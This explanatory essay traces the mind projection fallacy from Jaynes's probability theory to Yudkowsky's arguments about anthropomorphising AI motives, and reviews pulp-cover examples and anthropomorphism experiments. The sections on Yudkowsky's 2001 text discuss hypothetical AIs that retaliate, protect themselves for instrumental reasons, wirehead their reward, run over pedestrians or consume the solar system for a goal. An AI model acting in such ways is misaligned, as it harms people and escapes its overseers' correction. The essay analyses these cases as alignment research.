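# The mind projection fallacy as a diagnosis of optimism about AI motives

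## What is the mind projection fallacy?

The mind projection fallacy is the mistake of treating something in one's own mind, such as an imagined cause or a state of ignorance, as a property of the outside world. The physicist Edwin T. Jaynes named it in the late 1980s, during a long dispute over what probabilities are. Twenty years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence (AI), borrowed the term to explain why people expect artificial minds to want humanlike or kind things. Jaynes was writing mostly about coins, urns and electrons, and how well the diagnosis fits AI depends a good deal on what he meant by the term in those cases.

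Jaynes taught at Washington University in St. Louis and died in 1998. He is best known for the principle of maximum entropy, according to American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* (2004). Under this principle, you choose the probability distribution that leaves you most uncertain among those that agree with what you know, because any other choice would imply knowledge you don't have. Baierlein (2004), in a review of Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, sorts probability theorists into two schools. The frequency school defines a probability as the share of times an outcome turns up over many repetitions. The degree-of-belief school, whose members are usually called Bayesians, defines it as a measure of how strongly somebody's information supports a claim. Jaynes was a strict Bayesian who held that two people with the same information ought to assign the same probability.

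### Jaynes's two forms

The mind projection fallacy bothered Jaynes for about forty years before he named it. As an undergraduate, he learned an argument in quantum physics that identical particles behave differently because we cannot tell them apart. Later, at Berkeley, he heard J. Robert Oppenheimer present the same argument as a deep new insight. To Jaynes, this seemed to treat human ignorance as a physical cause, but he was too intimidated to object. Statisticians' talk of "random variables" troubled him similarly because it made randomness sound like a physical property of a quantity. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) dates his "sudden flash of understanding" to late 1987, when he saw that these were all the same error. He presented the idea at a 1988 workshop in Cambridge and published it the next year.

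That first printed account, Jaynes's *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989), explains the name with a film projector. The film holds only marks on a tiny strip, yet the audience sees solid objects moving across a large screen. People are tempted to do the same with their thoughts, he wrote, and to take what is on the strip for something on the screen. The 1990 paper splits the error into two forms:

- **Form A:** my own imagination → a real property of nature.
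- **Form B:** my own ignorance → nature is indeterminate.

Form A is the error of taking an imagined cause for a fact without testing it. Jaynes did not object to imagination itself. He counted Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein among his heroes because they had imagined the right hypothesis. On his account, a scientist treats an imagined cause as a guess, and is ready to test and reject a hundred such guesses.

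His example of form B was a computer program that produces a stream of events by a complicated rule, with each event completely determined by the ones before it. Such a program can produce the same long-run counts as a textbook random process. An experimenter who doesn't know the rule has almost no chance of finding it by collecting more data, and may announce that there is no rule, mistaking their own ignorance for a fact about the program.

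Jaynes thought everyday grammar made both forms easy to fall into. Jaynes (2003), in the posthumous textbook *Probability Theory*, compares two sentences, "The room is noisy" and "There is noise in the room". The first reports how the room strikes the speaker, while the second asserts that something physically exists there. English uses "is" for both, so a report about oneself can easily pass for a report about the room. (Turkish, he says, has different words for the two, and a visitor who picks the wrong one will not be understood.)

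### A coin under a hand

The stock example is a coin that you toss, catch on your wrist and cover before anyone can see it. The coin is already heads or tails, but you would still be right to give heads a probability of 0.5. Now a friend lifts the edge of your hand, sees heads, and says nothing. Your friend's probability for heads is now close to 1, while yours is still 0.5, and neither of you has made a mistake. If the 0.5 were a property of the coin, like its weight, your friend could not be right to assign a different probability to the same coin at the same moment.

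A third person may have noticed that the coin was heads-up on your thumb before the toss, which is slight evidence that it will land heads. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 coin flips by 48 people. The coins landed on the side they started from 178,079 times, or 50.8% of the time, probably because a slight wobble keeps the starting side facing up for more of the flight. Counted without regard to the starting side, 50.0% of the flips landed heads. The third person should therefore assign heads a probability of about 0.508. A fourth person who also knew your record as a tosser might adjust that probability, since individual same-side rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%.

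Yudkowsky's *Probability is in the Mind* (2008) uses a harder case. Somebody tells you that a coin is biased, but not which way or by how much. A strict frequentist will say that heads can have any probability except 0.5. A Bayesian will still say 0.5. If the coin favours one side 80% of the time and you have no idea which side, your probability for heads is half of 0.8 plus half of 0.2, which is 0.5, and the result is the same for any other bias.

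Jaynes tossed a lopsided jar lid and found that how often it landed heads depended on the throw as well as the lid, so no single number described the lid. This addresses the objection that a biased coin has a tendency of its own, whatever anybody knows about it. His draft chapter *Physics of "Random Experiments"* (1994) gives the results of tossing the lid about six feet up and letting it fall on linoleum. When he spun it so as to keep heads uppermost, it came up heads 99 times in 100. The same kind of throw aimed at tails gave no heads in 50 tosses. The lid gave no heads in 100 tosses when he made it spin on its edge, and 54 when he made it turn end over end.

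Frequencies are still real on this view. Jaynes regarded a frequency as a feature of the world that we measure, and a probability as something we assign based on what we know. The 50.8% in the coin study is a fact about those flips. The 0.508 that the third person assigns to the coin under your hand is a judgement based on that fact, and it becomes obsolete when you lift your hand. A probability can also be in the mind without being made up. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Subjective probability*, points out that a belief about whether the sky is cloudy is in someone's brain and still gets more accurate when that person looks up.

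### The quarrel over quantum theory

Jaynes's main example of form B was the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, which grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. Quantum mechanics generally gives only probabilities for the results of measurements. The Copenhagen interpretation treats the theory as complete, because it holds that a particle's unmeasured properties really are unfixed. Jaynes considered this the purest example of form B. He argued that an experiment can show only that nobody has found a cause for an event, not that the event has none. He also argued that physicists who believe there is no cause to find will not look very hard for one.

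Many physicists dispute this use of the idea, and they have a strong argument. In 1964 John Bell considered pairs of particles that interact and then separate. He showed that if the particles carry definite properties with them, and nothing done to one can affect its distant partner, the correlations between measurements on the two particles can't exceed a certain limit. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations above that limit, and experiments have found them.

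Jaynes replied that Bell had confused inference with physical influence, and he used an urn to show the difference. Suppose an urn holds two red and two white balls, and you draw two without putting any back, keeping the first one hidden. Your probability that the first ball is red is 1/2. If the second ball is red, that probability drops to 1/3, because only one of the other three balls is red. The second draw changed only what you know about the first ball. Jaynes argued that a measurement on one particle likewise changes only our knowledge of the other.

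The urn example is sound, but it doesn't refute Bell's theorem. In *Time, Finite Statistics, and Bell's Fifth Position*, Gill (2003) writes that Jaynes "completely missed the point", and notes that Bell had often made the same argument about inference himself. Gill restates the theorem as a challenge to a programmer, building on an idea that the physicist Steve Gull presented at the meeting where Jaynes spoke. Two computers may share any programs and data before each round. Each then receives a question chosen by a coin toss and must answer without seeing the other's question. No program can reliably reproduce the quantum correlations. Gill calculates that the probability of reaching them by luck over 15,000 rounds is below 1 in 10³², whichever school of probability one belongs to.

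Russell O'Connor, an admirer of Jaynes, reached a milder judgement in *Clearing Up "Clearing Up Mysteries"* (2015). He agrees with Jaynes that Bell's theorem doesn't prove that influences travel faster than light, but thinks Jaynes was wrong to hope for an underlying classical mechanism. Not everyone who treats probability as belief agrees with Jaynes here either. *A Critical, But Hopefully Cordial, QBist Reply to Ballentine* (2023) defends QBism, a school that treats quantum probabilities as an individual's own expectations, and explicitly declines to adopt Jaynes's version of the view.

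Physicists have not settled the underlying question. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (2025) covers a survey by the journal *Nature* that drew more than 1,100 responses. Asked about the wavefunction, the theory's mathematical description of a quantum state, 36% called it something real, 47% a useful tool and 8% a description of subjective beliefs. Copenhagen was the most popular interpretation, at 36%, while 7% preferred David Bohm's theory, in which particles have definite paths. Bohm's theory supplies the hidden causes that Jaynes wanted, but it requires influences between distant particles.

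Form B is the mistake of inferring "there is no cause" from "I see no cause". Pointing out this mistake cannot show that a cause exists, and it is no objection to a physicist who believes in indeterminism because of Bell's theorem and the experiments. The same limit applies when people use form B to criticize arguments for AI risk.

### From gods to machines

The 1990 paper opens with the origin of belief in gods, before it discusses physics. Jaynes supposed that early people knew nothing of physical law but were well aware of their own consciousness and will, so they would naturally ask of a storm "Who is causing it?" rather than what was causing it. He thought they answered by inventing gods with a consciousness and will like their own, plus the power to move things by thought, with one in charge of the weather and another of the seas. Jaynes calls this "the first form" of the mind projection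 fallacy. His account of prehistory is guesswork, supported by a line from Montaigne and no studies, but it shows that he thought the fallacy included attributing one's own consciousness and will to the causes of natural events.

What the god-makers did is usually called anthropomorphism, which means expecting humanlike thoughts, feelings or motives in something that is not human. The first page of Jaynes's paper already included it as the oldest case of form A, so Yudkowsky did not have to extend a technical point about probability very far to reach it.

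Jaynes never applied the fallacy to machines himself. The same paper has a section on artificial intelligence, but there he complains that the field was neglecting Bayesian methods. In the textbook he remarks that computers are safer than people for certain tasks because they don't get bored and don't pursue "hidden motives opposed to ours", but he was thinking of programs that carry out calculations. His example of gods also differs from the case of AI. A storm has no mind, so someone who sees an angry god in it is wrong to suppose a mind at all. An AI may well have something that works like a goal, and the mistake then would be to infer that goal from one's own.

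Yudkowsky was well placed to make that connection. A self-taught AI theorist, in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit concerned with making advanced AI safe, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. From 2007 to 2009 he wrote essays, often one a day, on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The essays moved in 2009 to a new site, LessWrong, where people still read and argue over them. They are quick, informal and full of examples. *Mind Projection Fallacy* went up on 11 March 2008. In it Yudkowsky credits Jaynes with the term, says that Jaynes cared most about probability, and extends the idea to other qualities that people read into things. His first example is an alien on a magazine cover who finds a human woman attractive.

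His argument also depends on the term "optimization process", which means anything that reliably steers outcomes toward some target, whether or not it thinks. Human planning and natural selection are both examples. An engineer who designs a wing pictures flight and wants it, but natural selection has produced wings several times without picturing or wanting anything, because animals that flew a little better left more offspring. The term lets us discuss which outcomes a system tends to produce without first imagining a person inside it. If you know only that an AI is a powerful optimization process, you can expect it to bring about some outcomes much more reliably than chance would, but you don't yet know which ones.

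## Was anthropomorphism first blamed for fears of AI?

In 2001, seven years before his essay on the mind projection fallacy, Yudkowsky used anthropomorphism mainly to explain why people feared AI. They expected a machine to resent its makers, hit back when attacked and put itself first, and he argued that they were attributing their own traits to it. By 2006 he was more worried about people who expected AI to be friendly.

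In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the early version at almost book length. "Friendly AI" is his term for an AI deliberately designed to have goals that are good for people. In the fourth chapter, "Beyond Anthropomorphism", he tries to separate habits of thought specific to humans from those any mind would have. He argues that people evolved instincts for guessing what other minds will do when the only intelligent beings they met were human, so nothing built into those instincts stops us applying them to other kinds of mind. He therefore avoided calling an AI "he" or "she", even for convenience, and borrowed "ve" from a Greg Egan novel.

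### A punch in the nose

In the chapter's main thought experiment, you punch an AI in the nose. A human would get a rush of adrenaline and form fists without consciously deciding to, and we would admire the person for not hitting back. Yudkowsky asks what an AI without those instincts would do if it had to work everything out from scratch.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has been punched in the nose. At first it would know only that something bad had happened to its nose, and the obvious remedy would be to stand somewhere else next time. To do better, it would have to realise that a human meant the fist to land, so moving won't help because the fist will follow. Even then, it might suppose that the punch served some purpose and ask whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. Once a programmer had explained that it shouldn't, it would ask the attacker to stop wanting this outcome.

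The AI would also have to work out that it was the target. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that runs a city's traffic and needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to model congestion. Somebody who hates the machine removes one gigabyte. The AI can tell that this interferes with its work, but it has no special reason to group its memory, disk space and code together as "me". It therefore can't easily tell an attack on itself from an attack on its memory or on the city's traffic. Experience of chess might help, since each player wants to prevent whatever the other wants. Yudkowsky thought the real breakthrough would be to see the attacker as that kind of opponent. He said people take this step for granted because they are born able to make it.

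The AI would still need a reason to hit back. It has no reason to want to harm a human as an end in itself, but people are less likely to hit you if they think you will hit back. To see this, the AI would need some game theory and some knowledge of how humans respond to threats. It would also have to consider the risk, because a crowd that forgives a human for punching back might want to destroy a machine that did the same.

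An AI might therefore retaliate, but only as a step toward some other goal. People kept telling Yudkowsky that an AI would notice how useful retaliation was and turn it into an instinct to save time. He replied that neurons work at about 200 steps a second, so a person under attack needs a ready-made response, but a processor running at two billion steps a second can repeat an argument it has already worked out in a tenth or a hundredth of a second. An instinct would make the response perhaps 1% faster, and it would also go off in situations where retaliating defeated the AI's own goals.

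This is a good case that vengefulness needs a cause, and that in humans the cause was evolution, but it is weaker as a case that no AI will be vengeful, because that depends on the AI starting from a blank slate. Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to read widely on the internet and find thousands, if not millions, of hints that humans punch back. In a footnote he allows that "a fairly stupid AI" could simply retrieve that answer from human literature. He adds that it might equally well burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more.

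### Selfishness as an added part

Yudkowsky used retaliation as a practice case because it was easy to explain. His argument depended on the claim that selfishness is an evolved trait too. By selfishness he meant any set of goals centred on whoever has them, not only greed. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so evolved creatures were almost bound to be selfish in this sense. People's goals have much the same structure, but they contain the word "I", which refers to a different person in each case.

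An AI has no such history. Yudkowsky held that a complex adaptation, a trait with many parts that work together, will not appear in source code by itself, any more than pizzas will start growing on palm trees. He suggested that a young Friendly AI, if asked about its own welfare, would reply, "The welfare of what?" An older one would understand the question but still not find it persuasive. It would maintain its own code because the code helps it to help people. Yudkowsky compared this to his computer, which he found very useful but did not value for its own sake.

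He called this difference the "foundation stone" of Friendly AI for a practical reason. If every mind started out selfish, a builder would have to suppress the selfishness or keep the AI enslaved, and he thought neither would work on an AI that could rewrite itself. If selfishness is an extra part, the builder can leave it out, and no hidden self-interest will conflict with the AI's other goals. A frequently asked question at the back of the text is whether AIs will decide to serve their own goals instead of humanity's. His answer begins, "What goals? Where would these goals come from?"

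He gave a similar account of self-deception. In his example, four equally able people want to be chief of a tribe. One admits to wanting the perks. Another wants to help the tribe and promises to do as well as anybody. The third says he will do much better than the rest and wrongly believes it, while the fourth says the same but is lying. The third attracts the most support, because he can make grand promises without lying and the tribe is good at spotting liars. Evolution therefore favours people who honestly overrate themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI without that evolutionary past is as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in some puddle as in its own favour. He then qualified this slightly, because a malfunction is more likely to affect something inside the AI than a tadpole.

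I would add one word of caution that the chapter's argument needs.

An AI with no built-in regard for itself might still protect itself as a means to its other goals. The text treats this self-protection as manageable in an AI that is already Friendly.

### Pleasure, revolt and friendship

Some people told Yudkowsky that any superintelligence would maximise its own pleasure and minimise its own pain, because nothing else would be rational. He replied that an AI could do by reasoning what pain does for humans, without having to feel anything. An AI that slips on a banana peel while crossing a room can work out that it should have looked at the floor, and give more weight in future to whichever part of itself had suggested looking. If it has broken a toe, it can conclude that putting weight on the toe would make it worse at crossing other rooms.

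A subtler version of the objection is that whatever registers success inside an AI will become what the AI really wants. It might then fill whole solar systems with storage for an ever larger pleasure score, a failure known as wireheading. Yudkowsky answered that an AI judges possible futures by its current goals. If it wants to help people and pictures a future where its goals have broken down and its score is enormous, it will react with "Uh oh", not "Oh boy". That follows if the AI compares futures this way, but doing so was a feature of the design he was proposing. Elsewhere in the text, he counts wireheading among the ways that Friendliness can fail.

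He dealt with revolt in a few lines, under the heading "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity". For millions of years, tribal politics helped to decide who got the food and the best mates, so people evolved to resent low status and to replace the chief when they got the chance. AIs have no such past, so he ruled out this resentment in them. He did not rule out that an AI might try to exterminate humanity, but he guaranteed that even then it would not make speeches about how humans had had their time, like the dinosaurs. The villain in *The Matrix* makes such a speech.

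Yudkowsky also used the argument against the hope that we can stay safe by treating AIs well, so that they will treat us well in turn. He divided friendship into two parts. The first is getting along with anyone who can help or hurt you, which makes sense whatever you want, even for an AI that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake or wipe us out. But that reason disappears once the AI is far stronger than people. The second is loyalty that outlasts its usefulness. He suggested that humans evolved this partly because people prefer allies who will stick by them, and that an AI would have it only if somebody designed it in. He saw no reason why "be friendly if people were kind to you" should be easier to build than "be friendly", and he thought the conditional version carried an extra risk, because the AI might repay humanity with 1% of the galaxy and keep the rest.

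So if you can't assume that an AI will avenge an injury, you can't assume that it will return a kindness either. The 2001 chapter has about two pages on the hope for gratitude and far more on fears.

### The dangers he did admit

Yudkowsky did not think AI was safe, but he complained that Hollywood had "trained us to worry about exactly the wrong things". His footnote about the traffic controller gives an example of what he thought people should worry about. If the AI treats congestion as bad in itself and has no idea why people want to get anywhere, it might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It would be an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad", rather than a fanatic who valued traffic above human life.

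In a larger example, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and the AI kills everyone by turning all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware. Yudkowsky thought this could happen if the AI failed to look far enough ahead, or if its programmers made the proof its only goal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". The first possibility did not worry him much. He argued that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice the problem, and that plenty of smaller mistakes would show up in the laboratory first.

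Mistaken fears mattered to him because they led to bad designs. People who expect an AI to rebel keep adding safeguards meant for one that has already turned against its makers. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He wanted programmers to work on what the AI wants, and he was optimistic about their chances. Although he counted unfriendly AI among the risks that could end humanity, he hoped to look back and say that the issue had never been in doubt.

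### The turn toward hopes

The replacement was a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. It explains anthropomorphism in much the same way, saying that we understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place, and that this works only for people. It also uses Jaynes's term, which has no entry in the 2001 text's long glossary. But the central mistake is now the false belief that an AI will be friendly. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who build an AI by accumulating algorithms that work, without understanding how the whole system works. They believe it will be friendly, though they can't say what would make it so, or exactly what they mean by the word. He writes that ignorance need not be deadly if you know that you are ignorant, and that the "obvious path to global catastrophe" is the mistaken belief that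 an AI will be friendly.

Yudkowsky applied the diagnosis to fears of AI before he applied it to hopes. In 2001 he mostly asked where an AI's malice would come from, and in the new chapter he asked the same about its kindness. He announced the draft to several mailing lists in June 2006, calling it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, and asked people to change any links to the older *Creating Friendly AI* so that they led to the chapter instead (Yudkowsky, 2006, *Two draft papers*).

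Yudkowsky's own change of mind had come earlier. In June 2002 a mailing-list reply, *Re: QUES: CFAI*, still described the 2001 text's model of morality as current. Late that year he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls his old faith that the Singularity, by which he meant the arrival of minds smarter than ours, would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". Even after he took up the problem of Friendly AI, he did not feel that failure was possible. He compares himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt because a fatal accident doesn't seem real.

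In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another essay from September 2008, Yudkowsky says that his "folly broke" when he first fully understood the idea of an optimization process. In 2002 he had thought he opposed humanlike designs for AI, but he was still looking to the human brain for inspiration. He used the new idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. He still called the system an Artificial Intelligence there, but warned that the term was misleading and that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

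*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* doesn't mention the 2006 chapter, so any link between the two is an inference, though a natural one. Yudkowsky had concluded that his own mistake was overconfidence, and he saw the same overconfidence in other people who wanted to build AI. He recalls that when he told them how small the target was, they asked how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery, so correcting their fears would not have slowed them down.

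He wrote in 2008 that he couldn't stand reading his early work, and he told readers on his homepage to assume that a different person of the same name had written anything from 2001 or earlier. But in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a forum thread from about ten years after the text came out, one reader picks out "Beyond Anthropomorphism" as particularly insightful. Another participant says that the 2004 paper has largely made the text obsolete. That paper revised the goals a Friendly AI should have, though, and the argument that revenge and selfishness are products of evolution doesn't depend on those goals.

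## What was the alien on the magazine cover meant to show?

Pulp science fiction magazines of the early and middle twentieth century sometimes had covers showing a monstrous alien carrying off an attractive woman in a torn dress. Fans called these aliens bug-eyed monsters. Yudkowsky made the covers his main example of the mind projection fallacy in the 2006 draft of his chapter on AI risk, which Oxford University Press published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He also opened his March 2008 post *Mind Projection Fallacy* with them. The alien isn't humanoid and has a separate evolutionary history, so he sees no reason for it to desire a human woman.

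Yudkowsky doubts that the artist thought about the alien's tastes at all. To the artist, the woman is simply sexy, and the torn dress makes her sexier. Nobody reasons that all minds are wired in much the same way, so a giant insect will probably find women attractive. The alien is a useful stand-in for an AI because most readers will see at once that its tastes needn't match their own.

### Two mistakes in one picture

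The artist first treats attractiveness as a fact about the woman, when it is a relation between her and whoever is looking. Yudkowsky describes this mistake in programming notation, with the brain storing Woman.sexiness alongside Woman.height and Woman.weight. The artist then assumes that the alien will notice her attractiveness and respond to it as he does.

People can make the first mistake without the second. Somebody may talk as if beauty were a property of a sunset and still not expect a bat to admire it. The second would also be a mistake on its own. A woman's height really is a fact about her, and an alien who measured it would get the same figure as anybody else, but it doesn't follow that the alien prefers tall women. The word "attractive" makes this easy to miss because it means that she attracts somebody but leaves out whom, so she seems to attract everyone.

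Jaynes's covered coin works the same way. If you think the probability of 0.5 belongs to the coin, you may expect your friend to accept an even bet on it, even though your friend has already seen that it's heads. You have treated your own uncertainty as a property of the coin and then used it to predict someone else's behaviour.

The artist's shortcut usually works among humans, and the chapter uses genetics to explain why. If a trait needs ten genes, each carried independently by half the population, only 1 person in 1,024 will have all ten. A gene that depends on another gives no reliable advantage until the other is common, so complicated machinery can evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly every member has it. People therefore differ in details but share the same basic emotions and show them with the same facial expressions.

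Yudkowsky thinks people also apply the shortcut to machines without noticing. His example is Agent Smith, the computer program in *The Matrix*, who at first seems cool and unemotional. Later, while interrogating a human prisoner, Smith says how much humanity disgusts him, and his face shows the ordinary human expression of disgust.

### One argument or two

Yudkowsky returned to the cover later in 2008, in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, and restated the mistake in terms of functions. A function takes one or more inputs, called arguments, and returns a result. He names the artist Fred and the alien Bloogah. Fred treats sexiness as a function of one argument:

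- sexiness(woman) → a number

It really has two:

- sexiness(admirer, woman) → a number

Whether someone is attractive depends on the admirer, just as whether a building is on the left or right side of the road depends on which way you are travelling.

There are still facts about attractiveness. If you fill in "Fred" as the admirer, attractiveness becomes a function of one argument, a fixed rule for scoring people on things like curves, skin and clothing. Programmers call this step currying, after the mathematician Haskell Curry. For example, if you give the function "plus" only the number 2, you get a new function that adds 2 to any number.

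Yudkowsky calls Fred's rule Sexiness_20934 and Bloogah's rule Sexiness_72546. The woman scores 5 on Fred's rule and 0.01 on Bloogah's, while a slime mould scores 3 on Bloogah's. Fred, Bloogah and everybody else can agree on all three numbers. Fred scores the woman correctly by his own rule, but he uses that score to predict a kidnapping that depends on Bloogah's rule.

Fred replies that the alien can see for itself how much nicer soft skin is than slimy scales. "It may be an alien, but it's not stupid," he says. Fred thinks that there is one correct score and that a clever creature will find it. But even if Bloogah were clever enough to calculate Fred's score perfectly, it would still carry off the slime mould, because calculating better doesn't change the rule it uses to choose a captive. The same objection applies to anyone who expects an AI to be kind merely because it is intelligent enough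 to know what people mean by kindness.

One reader complained that the post neglected how much human tastes have in common. Yudkowsky agreed that they share a great deal, and said people overlook this because it isn't worth reporting. He asked when anyone had last seen a man trying to mate with a giant bug. When everybody in a conversation judges attractiveness by nearly the same rule, leaving out the admirer does little harm, which may be why the habit is hard to notice. It can still cause trouble between humans. Another reader remarked that people will spend hours on message boards arguing that Fred is a fool for using function 20934 instead of 20935, which ranks people slightly differently.

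### The fallacy at one remove

Suppose you point out to the illustrator that a giant male bug would more likely desire giant female bugs. In the chapter, he comes up with a new story. Perhaps the alien starts out liking hard exoskeletons, he says, but once it meets human women, it will realise that their skin is much nicer. If its species has good enough technology, it will genetically engineer itself to like soft skin instead.

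Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy-at-one-remove". The illustrator no longer assumes that the alien shares his taste, but he assumes that it will reason its way to that taste, and he presents that taste as a neutral conclusion that any intelligent creature might reach.

The problem is the word "nicer", because an alien that likes exoskeletons will judge the proposed change by its current taste. By that taste the change is a bad idea, since the alien would end up pursuing creatures that don't appeal to it and ignoring the ones that do. It may be able to alter itself, but it has no reason to. For the alien to behave as the illustrator imagined, natural selection would also have had to give it a taste for having human tastes, which Yudkowsky calls "meta-sexiness". The AI he described in 2001, which pictured its own pleasure score soaring and thought "Uh oh", was also judging a change in its goals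 by its existing goals.

The gap is easier to see with the roles reversed. Humans may one day be able to re-engineer their own desires, but hardly anyone expects them to use the technology to make themselves attracted to beetles. *Mind Projection Fallacy* mentions Foglio and Pollotta's novel *Illegal Aliens*, in which humans land on a planet of intelligent insects and see a film advertisement that shows a human carrying off a bug in a delicate chiffon dress.

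Yudkowsky draws two warnings from the illustrator's reply. The first is that the human assumption can enter unnoticed at every step of a long chain of reasoning. The second is that if the illustrator began with a mental picture of a bug chasing a woman, that picture is why he believes the conclusion, whatever arguments he finds afterwards.

The second warning describes the illustrator fairly, but you can't use it to judge whether his new argument is any good. If he went looking for excuses and discovered that the aliens were descended from human colonists, the discovery would still count as evidence. His story about soft skin fails because it never explains why the alien would want to change, and you can see that without knowing how he thought of it.

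### Who were the covers for?

Some readers of *2-Place and 1-Place Words* thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the covers. One commented that the artists put beautiful women on them to appeal to buyers. Another thought Fred would really have said his job depended on selling comic books to teenage boys.

On this view, the torn dress reflects what the customers liked and isn't evidence of what anybody thought aliens liked. The alien might want a meal, a hostage or a specimen. The artist made its captive a pretty woman because a pretty woman in danger sold magazines. If most of the buyers were young men, this also explains why the covers didn't show men in torn shirts.

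This is a strong objection because it explains everything Yudkowsky points to without assuming the artist was confused. He doesn't name an artist or a magazine, or quote anyone on what the alien wanted. A story would be better evidence if its alien desired the woman and its author treated this as too natural to need explaining. One reader tentatively suggested the film *King Kong* as an example.

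Another reader defended the example as simply a picture that illustrates subjective evaluation well. That defence is good enough for *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, where Fred is openly invented. It doesn't work as well for the chapter, where Yudkowsky writes that "it would seem the artist believed" the alien would desire the woman. He then uses the cover to explain how people make this kind of mistake without realising it, which is a claim about how people think.

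If the covers were only marketing, that would not affect the argument about functions. Predicting Bloogah's choice from Fred's score would still be a mistake, even if no illustrator ever made it. But the covers would not be evidence that people make this mistake, let alone often.

Sympathetic readers had trouble finding other cases. The LessWrong discussion *Examples of the Mind Projection Fallacy?* begins with a writer reporting that a group had tried to list actual examples and found essentially two. One was probability, and the other was taste, where people confuse "I like this" with "this is good". The writer thought taste already covered the attractiveness example.

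Another participant gave a much better documented example than the magazine cover. A small child watches a puppet called Mary see a sweet put under box A. Mary leaves, the sweet is moved to box B, and the child is asked where Mary will look for it. Very young children tend to say box B, because that is where the sweet is. Older children realise that Mary doesn't know it has moved and will look under box A. Where Mary thinks the sweet is depends on what she has seen, but the younger children treat it as though it depended only on the sweet. They then use that mistake to predict what someone else will do, as Fred does.

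One commenter tried a version of the test on a three-year-old, who confidently gave the wrong answer. Another pointed out that a child might think the question is about the puppeteer, who did see the sweet move, in which case box B is the right answer. The test also differs from the cover because the children project a belief onto Mary, while the cover and the worry about AI are both about projecting a desire.

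### God, Uncomp and the crossword puzzle

Yudkowsky relied on a set of psychology experiments for evidence that adults do something similar. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) tested whether people who describe God in lofty theological terms still picture something like a man when they hear a story about him. Their volunteers were university students from several religions. Many were atheists or agnostics, and the experimenters asked them to answer as if God existed.

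Of the 18 students who completed both parts of the first study, 94% agreed that God can read minds, knows everything and can do several mental tasks at once. Nobody who answered the question about location said that God is in one place at a time.

The same students also listened to eight recorded stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy is swimming in a rocky river when his leg gets stuck, and he prays. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but before long he pushes a rock aside and frees the boy. After each story, the students had about two seconds per item to say whether the story had included a piece of information. Some items were plain facts, such as that the boy was swimming alone. Others added a human limitation that the story had never mentioned, such as that God had just finished answering the other prayer when he helped the boy, so the correct answer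 to these was always no.

The students got 86.2% of the plain items right but only 38.8% of the items about God, which is worse than guessing. They mostly "remembered" a God who did one thing at a time, moved from place to place and couldn't hear two birds singing over the noise of a jet.

Another 15 students heard nearly the same stories, but with a computer called Uncomp in place of God. The year is 4093, and the United Nations has built Uncomp to keep the peace and do good. It consists of pairs of tiny disks, one to sense and one to act, which cover every square centimetre of the earth. It has no central processor and never moves, but it can read minds and do many things in many places at once. Barrett and Keil read this description out twice and then gave the students a seven-question quiz on it, which 14 of the 15 answered perfectly. People in these stories call Uncomp rather than pray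 to God, and Uncomp helps a UN delegate with a crossword puzzle, where God had helped an angel.

The students did better with Uncomp than with God, but they still got only 49.1% of the items about Uncomp's limitations right, compared with 81.5% of the plain ones. Some recalled that Uncomp had moved, minutes after correctly answering that it couldn't. Yudkowsky took this as his key result. He wrote that even people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still picture it as humanlike, though not quite as humanlike as God.

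That is a reasonable reading, but 49.1% is also almost exactly what the students would have scored by guessing at random. Barrett and Keil suggest that the idea of Uncomp may have been too new and complicated for people to apply while following a story. Students who lost track of how Uncomp worked might have gone back to imagining it as humanlike, or they might just have guessed.

Better evidence that people add these limitations without prompting concerns God, not Uncomp. When 13 new students rewrote four of the God stories in their own words, 26 of the 52 versions contained human limitations that the originals didn't mention. Only two added anything to show that God lacked such limitations.

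### When the mistake went away

The chapter leaves out an experiment that complicates its account. Barrett and Keil gave printed copies of the stories to about 80 more students, who could take as long as they liked and look back at the text. Some groups read about God, one about Superman, and one about Mog, Beebo and Swek, three beings from another dimension with powers like God's. This last group could consult a written description of the beings at any time. The table gives each group's accuracy on the items about human limitations as a share of its accuracy on the plain items, so 100% would mean the group did equally well on both.

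| Main character | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46.1% |
| God, with an instruction to think of him as "radically different from a human" | 55.9% |
| God | 62.2% |
| God, after a survey about his powers | 76.6% |
| Mog, Beebo and Swek | 92.5% |

Yudkowsky called anthropomorphism insidious because people do it without intending to or noticing, even when they know better. The second row supports him. Telling people that God is nothing like a human didn't help, and the small difference from the plain God group could easily be due to chance. But the mistake almost disappeared when people had time to think and a list of specific facts to check. If the result carries over to AI, a general warning not to anthropomorphise will do very little, but a concrete description of how the system works may do a lot.

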